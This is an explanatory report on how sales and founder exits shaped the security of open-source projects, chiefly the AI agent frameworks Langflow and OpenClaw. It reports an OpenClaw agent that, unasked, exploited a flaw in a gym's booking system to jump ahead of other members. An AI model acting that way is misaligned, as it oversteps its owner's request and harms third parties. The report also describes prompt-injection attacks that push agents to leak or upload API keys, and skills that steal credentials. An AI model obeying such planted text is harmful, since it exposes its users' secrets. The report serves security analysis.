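In December 2015 the Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement with Oracle over Java's updates. According to the commission's complaint, Oracle told people that installing the latest update would keep their computers "safe and secure". But the update removed only the most recent earlier version, and not even that if it predated a release from late 2008. Someone who installed every update could therefore still have several old versions with well-known security holes that a malicious website could exploit.

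Oracle inherited this default from Sun, but it was responsible for leaving the problem in place for the next four years. The complaint quoted internal Oracle documents from 2011, which described the update mechanism as "not aggressive enough or simply not working". The Java installer didn't begin offering to remove old versions until August 2014. The settlement carried no fine, but Oracle had to warn users about old versions and help them uninstall them. The commission based its case on what Oracle had told consumers, and the case would have been harder to make if Oracle had promised nothing.

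Other flaws were new in Java 7, which Oracle released in July 2011. In April 2012 the Polish research company Security Explorations reported several of them, and by August attackers were using some. Oracle had planned its next Java patches for October but released an emergency patch at the end of August. In January 2013, after another attack on Java 7, the US Department of Homeland Security advised people to disable Java in their browsers.

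Oracle then spent heavily on security. It raised the default security level for Java programs in browsers, moved from three scheduled rounds of patches a year to four, and delayed Java 8 by about six months so that engineers could work on security. Oracle had owned Java for three years by then and had no plan to sell it, so an exit can't explain why it waited. This fits Anderson's account better, in which a company with a dominant product puts off security until the neglect becomes embarrassing. Sun was losing money when Oracle bought it, and it's unclear whether it would have moved any faster.

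### polyfill.io: a buyer with other plans

A polyfill is code that gives an old browser a feature it lacks. The free service polyfill.io, which began as a project at the *Financial Times*, worked out what each visitor's browser needed and supplied it. Website owners added one line to their pages, which made every visitor's browser fetch code from the polyfill.io address. Whoever controlled that address could run code in those browsers without the website owners' approval.

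In February 2024 a Chinese company called Funnull bought the polyfill.io domain and the project's GitHub account. Andrew Betts, who had created the original project but never owned the domain, told website owners to remove the code at once and said modern sites no longer needed it. The internet companies Cloudflare and Fastly set up safe copies within days. Many site owners did nothing, most likely because the service still worked and nobody on their staff remembered adding it.

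On 25 June the Dutch security company Sansec reported that the service was sending some mobile visitors to a betting site, and that more than 100,000 websites were still using it. The malicious code ran only on certain phones at certain hours and did not run when it detected a site administrator, which helps explain why few people noticed. The registrar suspended the domain that week, and Cloudflare began automatically replacing the address on sites that used its network. In May 2025 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Funnull for supporting online investment scams, citing the altered code among its reasons.

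More security work before the sale would have made no difference, because the code was sound until Funnull changed it. The licence didn't protect the websites either. It let anyone copy the code, and two large companies did, but the websites kept fetching it from the old address, which they trusted and Funnull had bought.

The developer of The Great Suspender, a browser extension with about two million users, sold it to an undisclosed buyer in June 2020, and Google removed it the following February because it contained malware. Small free projects are especially exposed to this risk because an honest buyer will pay little for a service without revenue, while a criminal may pay well for access to its users. A seller who takes the highest offer may therefore choose a malicious buyer, and usually bears none of the damage.

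An agent framework would be more valuable to such a buyer than either of these, because developers often install new versions automatically, and each version runs on a machine that holds passwords and keys. So far no buyer of a well-known framework has done this, and companies such as IBM and Workday would have a lot to lose if they did. The risk is greater with an abandoned project, or with one of the many small add-ons that a single person maintains.

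### nginx: the owner who reported more flaws

The web server nginx, which Igor Sysoev first released in 2004, delivers a large share of the world's web pages. F5, an American company that sells products for managing network traffic, bought the business behind it for $670m in May 2019. F5 closed its Moscow office in 2022, and Maxim Dounin, one of nginx's main developers, left the company but kept working on it as a volunteer.

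On 14 February 2024 F5 published fixes for two flaws in nginx's support for HTTP/3, a new version of the protocol that browsers use to request pages. An attacker could use them to crash part of the server. F5 gave each flaw a CVE number. Dounin objected that the feature was experimental and off by default, and that under the project's long-standing policy such flaws were ordinary bugs. He wrote that "non-technical management" at F5 had overruled the developers, and the same day he announced his own version of nginx, freenginx. F5 replied that people were already running the feature on live servers and needed to know about the danger.

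Here the new owner disclosed more than the old policy required. The warning helped anyone using the feature, and a company with large paying customers has good reason to give one. But nginx also lost a developer over the dispute who had known the code for more than a decade, and that experience is hard to replace. It isn't obvious whether users gained overall. The number of CVEs is a bad way to decide, because it went up when F5 changed what counted as one.

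F5 also attracts attackers who might not target a small open-source company. In October 2025 it disclosed that hackers working for a foreign state had had long-term access to its network and had taken source code for BIG-IP, its main product line. It found no evidence that they had reached the nginx code. Clement found a similar pattern in hospitals, where the increase in breaches was clearest among the buyers.

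### npm: a richer owner and a safer default

JavaScript programmers publish and download packages of code through a registry called npm. Until 2020 it belonged to npm, Inc., a venture-backed company that offered the registry for free and sold private accounts to businesses. The company struggled to make a profit and laid off staff in 2019. GitHub, a subsidiary of Microsoft, completed its purchase of npm in April 2020.

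Of the companies in these histories, npm, Inc. most resembled a framework start-up. Its weakest point was the login, because anyone who took over a developer's account could publish malware under a trusted name. In July 2018 an attacker did this with the popular package eslint-scope, using a password that its maintainer had also used on another site. npm, Inc. already offered two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, but made it optional. Every developer who declined it put other people's machines at risk, much like the careless programmer in Varian's model.

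In February 2022, GitHub began requiring two-factor authentication, which had been optional, for maintainers of the 100 npm packages that most others depended on. By the end of the year it had extended the requirement to maintainers of every package with more than a million weekly downloads or 500 dependent packages. In 2023 it let developers attach a signed record showing which source code a package came from. The earlier owner, npm, Inc., could have imposed the two-factor requirement, which needed no new technology, but it had far fewer people to deal with the developers who would have been locked out or annoyed.

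The improvement took almost two years to begin, and it followed a run of hijacked packages in the autumn of 2021. That November, GitHub also disclosed a flaw that would have let an attacker publish a new version of any package without permission. GitHub fixed it within six hours of hearing about it. Its logs went back only to September 2020, so nobody can say whether an attacker used the flaw before then. The flaw may well have been another problem that GitHub inherited.

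The new rule didn't stop every attack either. In September 2025 an attacker tricked the maintainer of several very popular packages into giving up both a password and a one-time login code. Later that month, a self-spreading program used stolen credentials to infect hundreds of packages. Still, a stolen password alone was no longer enough to compromise the biggest packages, as it had been in 2018. The sale probably helped bring about this improvement.

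### The sales nobody remembers

Four cases can show what is possible after a sale, but not how often it happens. All four are well known, and uneventful changes of ownership rarely attract attention. Suppose 1,000 projects change hands, and 20 of them end in disaster while 300 become safer. If the press reports every disaster but only five of the improvements, a reader who sees those 25 cases will conclude that four in five sales end badly, when the true figure is one in 50.

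Security improvements are hard to see from outside. If a new owner hires people who find and fix a dangerous flaw before anyone exploits it, the public record will contain a CVE and a patch. It would look much the same if the owner had been careless and an outsider had found the flaw.

Owners often sell because money has run out, and security work has usually suffered by then, so such a project might have had a breach under any owner. Clement dealt with part of this problem by comparing merging hospitals only with others that would merge later, but the histories have no comparison group. Some of the worst exposures in open-source software happened without any sale, as when MongoDB and Elasticsearch databases were left open to the internet because nobody had set a password.

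A fair study would start with a complete list of open-source projects that changed owners in a set period, including unremarkable ones, and match each with a similar project that didn't. For every serious flaw, the researcher would look up when the faulty code entered the project, when someone reported it and when the owner released a repair. Faulty code that predates the sale suggests the seller was responsible, while a long delay after a report suggests that whoever owned the project by then was. The public record already contains much of this information for Langflow, which had two new owners in 13 months.

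## What happened to Langflow's security as it was sold twice?

Langflow was insecure before it was first sold, and neither buyer fixed it quickly. Its best-known flaw, which arose under Logspace, was first publicly reported eight months before DataStax agreed to buy that company. Under DataStax, the maintainers required a login to use the faulty feature. They removed the flaw itself only under IBM, almost three years after the report, and DataStax and IBM had owned Langflow for most of that time.

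### A server that runs its users' code

People build agents in Langflow by placing boxes on a screen and connecting them. Each box does one job, such as searching a database, and contains Python code that the user can edit. The server has to run that code for the agent to work. *Unsafe at Any Speed* (Sunkavally, 2025), a report for the security company Horizon3.ai, called this "remote code execution as a feature". Langflow deliberately ran the code without a sandbox.

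By default, Langflow also logged in every visitor as a superuser, an administrator with full control. According to older Langflow documentation, this kept the behaviour of versions before 0.5, which let people in without a password. Operators could turn off the automatic login if they knew about the setting.

People give Langflow the passwords and API keys that their agents need, so an intruder could steal many credentials. Langflow stores them encrypted, but Obsidian Security, which examined the software in 2025, pointed out that an attacker who controls the server can easily decrypt them.

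These choices are reasonable for one person trying out Langflow on a laptop but dangerous on a server that strangers can reach. Sunkavally cited a count of more than 500 such servers in April 2025. Most of their operators had turned the login on, according to Sunkavally, but the first flaw let attackers in anyway.

### The first flaw: 585 days to a login

When a user edits a box, Langflow checks the new code for mistakes. The server did this partly by running the code. The endpoint for the check (the address that receives these requests) didn't require a login, even on servers where the operator had required one everywhere else. A stranger could therefore send code to the server, which would run some of it.

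A GitHub user publicly reported the flaw on 27 July 2023, according to Obsidian Security's history of it. Langflow was only months old. Its founders still owned it when DataStax announced the purchase on 4 April 2024, and they had not fixed the flaw. Co-founder Rodrigo Nader told Blocks and Files that under DataStax they would be "fully focused on the execution of our product vision, roadmap, and community collaboration".

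The flaw received a CVE that year. Miggo's *CVE-2024-48061* traces that entry to the same endpoint and GitHub report. In November 2024, seven months after DataStax announced its purchase of Langflow, another GitHub user proposed a fix, but the project never adopted it, because it would have broken existing features.

Sunkavally noticed the suspicious endpoint in February 2025, within minutes of opening the source code. Horizon3.ai reported it privately on GitHub on 22 February, then tried a public GitHub post, DataStax's account on the bug-reporting service HackerOne, and email. DataStax acknowledged the email on 26 February, the day after DBTA reported that IBM intended to buy the company.

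Obsidian dates the fix to 3 March 2025, 585 days after the first report. Sunkavally, whose log is more detailed, dates the proposed change to 4 March and its acceptance to 5 March. Users received the fix in version 1.3.0 on 31 March, 613 days after the first report. Of those days, 252 came before DataStax announced its purchase and 361 came after.

The maintainers accepted a repair 11 days after Horizon3.ai's report but had left the public report open for 19 months. Much of the difference may be due to who reported the flaw. Horizon3.ai pressed DataStax through several channels and had already added the attack to its own testing product. The pending sale may also have sped up the repair, but neither timeline shows whether it did.

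Attackers soon exploited servers that hadn't been updated. A working attack appeared online on 9 April, and CISA added the flaw to its KEV catalog on 5 May, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025). The listing evidently didn't stop IBM from completing its purchase of DataStax later that month. Langflow was a small part of what IBM was buying.

### Getting around the login

The fix required people to log in first, but the server still ran the code it was checking. The login requirement made little difference under the default settings, because Langflow logged everyone in automatically. In 2026, IBM described this combination and said it affected all default installations where an attacker could reach the endpoint.

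Langflow was still vulnerable when operators had turned on the login. A browser stops one website from reading a visitor's data on another unless the second site permits it, and Langflow's default settings gave that permission to every website. The browser would also send the cookie that renews a Langflow login. If someone logged in to Langflow opened a malicious web page, the attacker could therefore get a valid login and use it to run code through the same checking endpoint. This worked even on a company's internal server, because the request came from the employee's browser.

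Obsidian reported this flaw, CVE-2025-34291, on 29 July 2025, two months after IBM had taken over. Langflow's developers proposed a change to the cookies that day, but it didn't affect the vulnerable cookie. Obsidian asked for updates in August and twice in September. Version 1.6.0, released on 25 September, let operators choose which websites to trust, but operators who kept the default settings were as exposed as before.

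On 3 October DataStax replied, "this is with the team." Obsidian published on 4 November, 98 days after its report, while the default was still unsafe. The developers had promised safer settings for version 1.7. Obsidian thought they were moving slowly for fear that stricter settings would break installations whose web pages and server had separate addresses. A similar concern had ended the 2024 repair attempt.

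Other researchers had the same trouble that summer. Zero Day Initiative, a programme of the security company Trend Micro, privately reports flaws to software makers and publishes them if they go unfixed. It sent Langflow four reports on 18 July 2025, including one about the code check. According to Zero Day Initiative (2026), it asked for updates in September and for a fix in October, and warned in December that it would publish. It published the four flaws on 9 January 2026, 175 days after reporting them, and its only practical advice was to restrict access to Langflow. It also published a fifth flaw that day, which it had reported in August.

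### The attacks of 2026

In March 2026 a similar flaw came to light at another endpoint. Langflow lets people publish an agent for visitors to try without logging in. The server should have run only the published version, but visitors could send a replacement containing their own code (OSV, *PYSEC-2026-379*, 2026). Langflow couldn't reuse its March 2025 fix, a compulsory login, because that would have defeated the purpose of the feature. Attackers were using the flaw within about 20 hours of its disclosure, according to *Understanding Langflow CVE-2026-55255* (Clark, 2026).

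Sources differ on how many Langflow flaws attackers have used. The most direct count comes from VulnCheck, a company that tracks such attacks. In *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity counted one before 2026 and 11 more between January and mid-August of that year. By then, CISA had listed six of the 12, adding five of them in 2026.

VulnCheck also set up decoy servers running vulnerable versions of Langflow and recorded more than 15,000 successful attacks on them through three of the flaws. Because the servers were decoys, that figure measures attackers' interest rather than the number of victims. VulnCheck's internet scans found hundreds of vulnerable servers belonging to other people.

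One decoy, with automatic login switched on, went online on 12 May 2026. An attacker was running commands on it eight days later and eventually ran a program that collected passwords and keys. An attacker got into another decoy through the flaw that version 1.3.0 had fixed a year earlier, and used the server to mine cryptocurrency.

Clark, of the security company Sysdig, described an attacker who also wanted computing power and credentials. The attacker's script began each round by trying the automatic login. It also prompted one of the victim's agents to "leak api keys". Both requests relied on Langflow's ordinary features.

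### What IBM repaired

IBM dealt with the older causes in the summer of 2026. On 2 July, it disclosed in *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint* (2026) that Langflow's automatic login gave anyone on the network a superuser token (a string of characters that stands in for a password) valid for 365 days. IBM told users to install version 1.10.1.

The same version stopped the server from running code to check it, almost three years after the first report. According to IBM's *Code Injection Vulnerability in Code Validation Endpoint*, the developers removed that step and left a check that only translates the code into a form the computer could run. Langflow had evidently never needed to run the code at that point, since the existing tests of the checking feature still passed, as Vaghela noted in *Langflow AI Untrusted Control Sphere Remote Code Execution*.

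Some operators were still exposed after they replaced Langflow's automatic login with a proper one. Automatic login created a superuser account whose name and password were both "langflow". According to Horizon3.ai's *Hardcoded Langflow Default Superuser Vulnerability*, that account could remain after the switch in version 1.10.1 and earlier, so anyone who knew the published password could use it. Langflow has since stopped creating or accepting those credentials.

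On 21 August, IBM disclosed five more flaws in its bulletin *Langflow is affected by multiple authentication bypass, path traversal, authorization...*, and described one as "an incomplete fix of a prior remediation". Another IBM bulletin concerned a feature, added in version 1.11 in July 2026, that lets agents built by different companies work together. Langflow already had a guard that stopped strangers from running code through published agents, but the developers hadn't applied it to the new feature. Neither Logspace nor DataStax can be blamed for that omission.

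### The defaults in late 2026

Since version 1.13, released on 22 October 2026, the official packages have required a login by default. Langflow lists this under "breaking changes" because people who relied on the automatic login can lose access to their work if they upgrade without first setting a password. Vaghela dates the change to version 1.11 for one type of package, Docker images.

The new default doesn't protect existing installations that explicitly turn on automatic login, because they keep that setting after an upgrade. According to Langflow's *API keys and authentication*, switching automatic login off also doesn't cancel sessions that the server has already granted.

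The developers kept only half of their promise about malicious web pages. By default, browsers no longer send Langflow's renewal cookie with requests from other sites, which should block the attack that Obsidian found. But Langflow still accepts requests from any website, with login credentials attached, and its maintainers warn that this can be a security risk in production.

Users can still write their own code by default, as one would expect of this product. Operators can now forbid this or turn on a sandbox, but the sandbox covers only two of the tools that run code, so operators have to block the others separately. The maintainers say that these settings "do not provide full user isolation", so people who don't trust each other shouldn't share a server.

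Much therefore still depends on whoever installs Langflow. IBM says in its bulletins that customers are responsible for assessing how a flaw affects them. Customers also lost one alternative to running the software themselves when DataStax withdrew its hosted version on 9 April 2026. DataStax's *Astra DB Serverless release notes* announced the withdrawal and suggested the free edition instead, but gave no reason.

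The table sets the main events beside the owner at the time. For the first sale, it uses the date of the announcement.

| Date | Owner | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Logspace | Langflow appears, with the faulty code check | Blocks and Files; Sunkavally |
| 27 July 2023 | Logspace | First public report of the flaw | Obsidian Security |
| 4 April 2024 | DataStax | DataStax announces its purchase of Logspace | DataStax |
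| 10 November 2024 | DataStax | A GitHub user proposes a repair, later abandoned | Obsidian Security |
| 31 March 2025 | DataStax | Version 1.3.0 puts a login in front of the code check | Sunkavally |
| 5 May 2025 | DataStax | CISA lists the flaw as exploited | CIRCL |
| May 2025 | IBM | IBM completes its purchase of DataStax | DBTA |
| 18 July 2025 | IBM | Zero Day Initiative reports four flaws | Zero Day Initiative |
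| 29 July 2025 | IBM | Obsidian reports the attack through a web page | Obsidian Security |
| 25 September 2025 | IBM | Version 1.6.0 offers a safer setting but keeps the unsafe default | Obsidian Security |
| 9 January 2026 | IBM | Zero Day Initiative publishes its findings without a fix | Zero Day Initiative |
| 25 March 2026 | IBM | CISA lists the flaw in published agents | Reiter and colleagues |
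| By 2 July 2026 | IBM | Version 1.10.1 stops running code in order to check it | IBM |
| 22 October 2026 | IBM | Version 1.13 requires a login by default | Langflow |

### Did the prospect of a sale cause this?

The founders' neglect of security is the easiest part to establish. They wrote the code check, chose the automatic login, and took eight months to fix a publicly reported problem. This fits the theory that founders who expect to sell leave security to the buyer, but a small team with a new product, few users and too much to do might have done the same. Logspace had no venture investors pressing for growth, and there is no public evidence that the founders were planning a sale in the summer of 2023.

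DataStax's behaviour fits the theory a little better. It had more staff than Logspace, and it left the flaw in place while moving towards its own sale. Less than 11 months after DataStax announced its purchase of Langflow, IBM announced that it would buy DataStax. But the maintainers said they dropped the 2024 repair because it would break existing features, and an owner with no plans to sell would have had the same worry.

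IBM's record is the strongest evidence against blaming the exit for most of the delay. IBM was not preparing to sell Langflow and could easily afford the work, yet it took about 17 months after the purchase to change the login default. Langflow announced six versions with new features between March and October 2026, and only the last included the safer login. IBM appears to have preferred features and compatibility, as the smaller companies before it did.

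IBM eventually made Langflow safer. It removed the old code check and moved vulnerability reports from GitHub to its own HackerOne programme, a move Langflow announced around version 1.9. This may keep researchers from again spending months asking for news and hearing little. As with npm, security improved slowly under a richer owner. Logspace might have taken even longer on its own, or run out of money first.

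Some of Langflow's danger comes from what it does, whoever owns it. IBM's *Langflow OSS is affected by arbitrary code execution in custom component validation* and related enforcement bulletin describes custom Python code as a supported feature, and no patch can make that harmless. This explains why each flaw did so much damage, but not why the flaws lasted so long. The code check worked just as well without running anything, and operators had been able to require a login for years before it became the default.

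The jump in exploited flaws in 2026 is weak evidence that Langflow's code got worse under IBM. Langflow had become a much more attractive target as its GitHub stars rose from about 50,000 in April 2025 to 153,000 by the time of VulnCheck's count. One of the 11 newly exploited flaws, CVE-2024-37014, already had a public identifier in April 2025, when Sunkavally dismissed it as questionable because it seemed to assume a server without a login or an attacker who already had a login. VulnCheck first recorded its use in August 2026. IBM was also publishing many flaws itself, and an owner that discloses more will seem to have a less secure product, as with F5 and nginx.

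The version numbers in IBM's bulletins don't show which owner introduced each flaw. Many bulletins give 1.0.0 as the first affected version, but IBM lists only versions it still supports and warns that older ones may be affected too. For most of the 2026 flaws, someone would have to search the public change history to find when the faulty line was added. Logspace introduced the code check and the automatic login, and both remained throughout DataStax's ownership and for more than a year of IBM's.

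## What happened to OpenClaw's security before and after its founder joined OpenAI?

Unlike Langflow's founders, who had a company to sell, OpenClaw's founder, Steinberger, had no company or investors behind the project. Pressure from venture funds therefore can't have caused OpenClaw's early weaknesses, which security researchers were warning people about within three months of its release. Steinberger's exit was also unusual, because he took a job at OpenAI and stayed in charge of the code.

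### A weekend project with access to everything

OpenClaw began as a weekend project in November 2025, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*. It became famous in late January 2026, under the earlier names Clawdbot and Moltbot. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) reports that by 29 January it had collected more than 85,000 GitHub stars in about a week. This was one of several warnings that winter from security companies, which sell protection against the dangers they describe. But others were worried too, including China's industry ministry, which issued a notice about OpenClaw, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Hires OpenClaw Creator Peter Steinberger*.

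*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) calls agents of this kind "insecure by default" and attributes this to a combination of four features: they read text from strangers, act without supervision, accept add-ons and have extensive access to the computers they run on. The last three are the reasons people install them. Shea-Blymyer, an expert whom Fortune (2026) interviewed for a 12 February article, said that more access makes such systems more fun but also more dangerous.

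OpenClaw's developers did some security work during those weeks. By 25 January they had written a command that looks for dangerous settings and can repair some of them, according to OpenClaw's *Security* (2026). The same month, they changed the default from responding to everyone to pairing, which requires the owner to approve a new contact first. Fort, in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, took this change as an acknowledgement that people were using OpenClaw seriously before its developers had worked out its security. Fort co-founded AISLE, a company whose AI system searches code for flaws.

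### Counting exposed installations

OpenClaw's central program is the gateway, which holds the credentials, receives messages and passes requests to the model. In versions up to early February 2026, the gateway by default accepted connections only from the machine it ran on, according to an advisory that GitLab lists. Strangers on the internet therefore could not connect directly to a gateway that used the default settings.

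Many people did change something. Fort cited a count of more than 42,000 gateways exposed to the internet, 93% of them vulnerable "through default configurations". The article doesn't name the researchers or give the date and method of their scan, so the figure is hard to judge. Such scans normally count machines that answer in a recognisable way, not break-ins, and may include test machines and decoys.

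The 93% also seems to contradict the safe default. One possible explanation is a reverse proxy, a program that receives requests from the internet and forwards them to another program on the same machine. The gateway automatically trusted local requests, and it could have treated forwarded requests as local. The security guide on OpenClaw's website in May 2026 describes a check against this mistake. If this was the cause, OpenClaw was safe from such requests on a laptop but became unsafe, without warning the owner, once it was put behind a reverse proxy, a common step in setting up a server.

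Langflow's first flaw let strangers in even where the operator had turned on the login. OpenClaw's operators, unlike Langflow's, share the blame for these installations, because most of those whose installations were exposed had presumably opened the gateway themselves or paid a hosting company that did. But OpenClaw's developers could foresee that many new users would know little about servers.

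### Add-ons that steal passwords

OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills, are folders of written instructions for the agent, sometimes with scripts. Anyone can offer one on the project's marketplace, ClawHub. A sponsored article on Cybersecurity Dive describes a skill that looked normal, but its instructions led to a program that virus scanners identified as Mac malware, of a type that collects saved passwords, API keys and the cookies that keep a browser logged in.

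Attackers had uploaded malicious skills before Steinberger's exit and were still doing so more than four months later. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*, reported a new batch on 25 June, including two that stole data from Macs.

Steinberger wrote on OpenClaw's blog in the spring that the team had closed more than 700 moderation cases on ClawHub in a month. About 460 were appeals from authors whose harmless skills the automatic scanner had flagged. A stricter scanner would have caught more malware but annoyed more of these authors. Anderson described the same pressure on Microsoft in the 1990s, when it needed outside developers to write software for Windows.

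### From hobby to foundation

Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI on 14 February 2026, two days after the Fortune article. He wrote that people had been asking how they could invest, and that he had spent the previous week in San Francisco talking with the major AI labs.

The foundation Steinberger had promised took about five months to set up. In March, Dave Morin discussed the plans in This Week in Startups' *How the OpenClaw foundation bullet-proofed its future (w/Dave Morin)* (2026). According to the episode's summary, Steinberger "retains directional control". The foundation formally launched in July, and OpenClaw's announcement listed the project's first full-time team, six engineers and four people in operations. It named the University of Michigan as the largest donor and OpenAI, Offline Holdings and Lobster Computer Company as other major donors, but gave no amounts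 for any of them.

Ownership of the code is less clear than ownership of a company would be. Under the MIT licence, anyone can copy OpenClaw and continue developing it under another name, and nobody can withdraw the versions already published. The announcement leaves out who holds the copyright and the trademark. The trademark could matter more, since most users would probably stay with whichever version kept the name.

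According to the announcement, "Peter keeps making the calls" on technical matters. The foundation also has a technical steering committee, but the announcement doesn't mention the committee or whether it could overrule him.

Besides the security software mentioned earlier, OpenAI gives OpenClaw money and the computing power to run OpenAI's models. It has also set up Claw Labs, a team under Steinberger that works on improving both OpenClaw and OpenAI's own products. OpenAI has committed to supporting OpenClaw as an open and independent project, though the terms of that commitment aren't public.

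### Is OpenClaw independent of OpenAI?

Steinberger answered on X, "OpenAI hired me, not OpenClaw." A good deal of evidence supports this. OpenClaw's largest donor is a university. Red Hat, an IBM subsidiary that sells support for open-source software, employs one of the core maintainers and has a team working on the project. Microsoft contributes code and has built a product on OpenClaw, and NVIDIA distributes a version that works with open models. If OpenAI tried to use the project for its own purposes, these companies could copy the code and develop it separately, and they have enough engineers to maintain it.

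The argument that OpenClaw depends on OpenAI rests mostly on Steinberger, whose employer sells ChatGPT Work, a product that does many of the same things as OpenClaw. This can matter even if he acts in good faith, because someone who runs a team at OpenAI will hear about its priorities every day and about those of Anthropic's customers much less often.

OpenAI has little reason to want OpenClaw insecure, because a serious breach would embarrass the company. A more likely problem is that users of OpenAI's models get the best protection first. In the spring, Steinberger advised people using GPT models to run them through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, because they would then inherit its controls, including a check on each action. This was good advice for them, but it didn't much help people running Claude or an open model. OpenClaw's own approval system has since improved for all users, which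 somewhat weakens this concern.

We can't tell how much OpenClaw would suffer if OpenAI withdrew without knowing the company's share of the foundation's budget. The project would at least keep its code, and it would keep most of its maintainers if other donors replaced the money.

### What 1,309 advisories measure

A researcher who finds a flaw in a GitHub project can send the maintainers a private report called a security advisory. The maintainers then publish it, usually with a fix, or close it.

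The day after Steinberger joined OpenAI, Fort counted 73 published advisories for OpenClaw. AISLE had found 15 of these flaws in a couple of weeks. One was critical. Owners could limit which phone numbers OpenClaw answered, but the check also accepted callers with no number, so an anonymous caller could reach the agent and its tools. In most of the other 14, OpenClaw also failed to verify who was giving the agent orders.

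Vincent Koc was the next most productive reporter, with nine reports. Koc told GitHub that he turned to security to get Steinberger's attention because Steinberger had been ignoring him. It evidently worked, since Koc is now the foundation's chief architect.

According to Steinberger, GitHub showed 1,309 advisories from 10 January to 30 April. The maintainers had published 535, closed 746 as invalid, and were presumably still considering the other 28. Published advisories rose from about two a day before the exit to about six a day after it. That seems to fit the theory that quality collapses as soon as the founder has his reward.

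But far more people were looking for flaws by then. If AISLE had spent its two weeks on another framework, OpenClaw would have had about 58 published advisories instead of 73, with the same code. Reports also take time to process, and a flaw reported in April may have been there since November. Steinberger said that new reports had dropped significantly over the previous few months.

He also complained about the quality of the reports. OpenClaw's maintainers rejected 95 of the 109 reports that claimed to describe a critical flaw. AI tools can produce a convincing description of a flaw that doesn't exist, and a CVE in a famous project looks good on a researcher's résumé. In January, the project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for bug reports because so many were worthless.

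But the maintainers decide which reports are valid, and their rules favor OpenClaw. According to OpenClaw's security guide, prompt injection counts as a vulnerability only if the attack also gets past a login, a permission rule, a sandbox or some other barrier. This is reasonable up to a point. For example, one report that Steinberger mocked treated an agent's ability to run commands as a vulnerability, although the agent was built to run them.

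But in the email attack that Shan and colleagues described, hidden text gets the agent to upload the user's keys, and OpenClaw's default settings may include no sandbox or approval rule to stop it. The maintainers could then correctly close a report of the attack as invalid under their own rules, even though the user had lost the keys. So the figure of 535 probably overstates how bad OpenClaw's code was compared with less famous projects, while the 746 rejected reports may include some real dangers.

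### Security work after the exit

Before the exit, Steinberger made every release himself. By the spring he shared that job with a foundation employee, and each release had to pass a series of checks. Automatic tests now ran the agent on every proposed code change. The maintainers moved many functions out of the core program into optional plugins, which leaves less code for an attacker to exploit on any one machine. They also began replacing passwords and keys in the agent's working text with references to them, to keep the real ones out of logs and prompts to the model.

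Steinberger wrote that most of this hardening dealt with threats in installations shared by several people, which "most users never hit". The team did it because companies were now running OpenClaw in production. That fits the argument that large customers bring about security improvements, although these companies contributed staff in several cases rather than paying for the software. They had the most to gain from a secure OpenClaw, and in Varian's model such participants do the work for everyone else.

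The security consultancy Trail of Bits then audited the code as part of OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme. The project published a recap on 21 September 2026. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of that recap, the auditors confirmed 24 flaws, none of them critical. Two were high severity, 16 medium and six low. The developers had fixed everything that needed fixing by the time the recap appeared.

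Several of the flaws had similar causes. When one agent passed part of a task to another, the limits on the first agent didn't always apply to the second. In other places, OpenClaw checked one thing and then acted on something slightly different. An agent partway through a long task could also keep using access that its owner had withdrawn.

The founder's employer sponsored this audit, and Anderson's experience with evaluators who depend on an interested party is a reason for caution. Still, the auditors found 24 more flaws in a program that already had over 500 published advisories, which suggests that they looked hard. Two of these flaws were serious, and outsiders had missed them despite months of attention.

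Some of the money and staff also went into maintaining older versions, which a hobby project would rarely do. On 10 November 2026, OpenClaw released security fixes for people still using the September version, according to Releasebot's *OpenClaw Release Notes* (2026).

### What the agent may do without asking

OpenClaw's defaults restrict who can reach the agent much more than what it can do. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* states that the sandbox is off by default and that commands run on the user's machine without prompting them. The table shows the main defaults, based on OpenClaw's documentation and reports on version 2.0. Version 2.0, also called 2026.8.1, came out at the end of August 2026.

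| Control | Default | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Connections to the gateway from other machines | Blocked, and impossible to open without setting up a login | OpenClaw |
| Messages from new contacts | Owner approves the contact first, since January 2026 | Fort |
| Approval before the agent runs a command | Off | OpenClaw |
| Sandbox | Off | TechSpot |
| Limit on where one of the file-editing tools can make changes | On | OpenClaw |
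| Encryption of the new store for credentials | None | ClawBeat |

The last row comes from ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), which summarizes an article in *The Register*.

Since version 2.0, users who want more control have been able to choose one of four modes for each session. According to OpenClaw's *Policy as code*, read-only mode removes the agent's editing tools altogether, so instructions in a malicious email can't get the agent to use them. In guarded mode, a person must approve any command that isn't on an approved list. Workspace mode limits the agent to one folder and has a language model review its actions, with a person as backup. Full access, the default unless other settings restrict the agent, requires no approvals.

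Approvals have become stricter. According to OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, each approval now applies to an exact command from a particular session, and OpenClaw checks again before running a script that has changed since a person approved it. These changes took a lot of work, but they don't help people who leave the default in place. Sessions from before the upgrade also kept their old settings.

An agent with full access can make some changes to OpenClaw's configuration without asking, although other restrictions still apply, according to OpenClaw. The command that checks for dangerous settings warns about unrestricted commands, but its automatic repair leaves them unrestricted and doesn't turn on the sandbox. The newest stable release, 2026.11.3 of 10 November, fixed several credential leaks between parts of the program but added no new settings.

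OpenClaw can cause harm even without an attacker. In August 2026, TechSpot described an Australian man who asked it to book a morning gym class. Without being told to, the agent found and exploited a flaw in the gym's booking software to get ahead of other members. A login would have made no difference, since the request came from the owner. Guarded mode might have helped if the agent had needed a command not on the approved list and the owner had read the approval prompt carefully.

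Steinberger told GitHub that it is "a hard game to find the right balance" between convenience and safe defaults. When the maintainers restricted which files the agent could reach, users complained. The security guide calls the lack of approval prompts "intentional UX". People who approve 50 harmless commands a day may stop reading them, so prompting for every command isn't obviously the safest default. A sandbox needs less attention from the user, but it keeps the agent away from the files and programs that many people installed OpenClaw to handle.

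### The "Agents of Chaos" dispute

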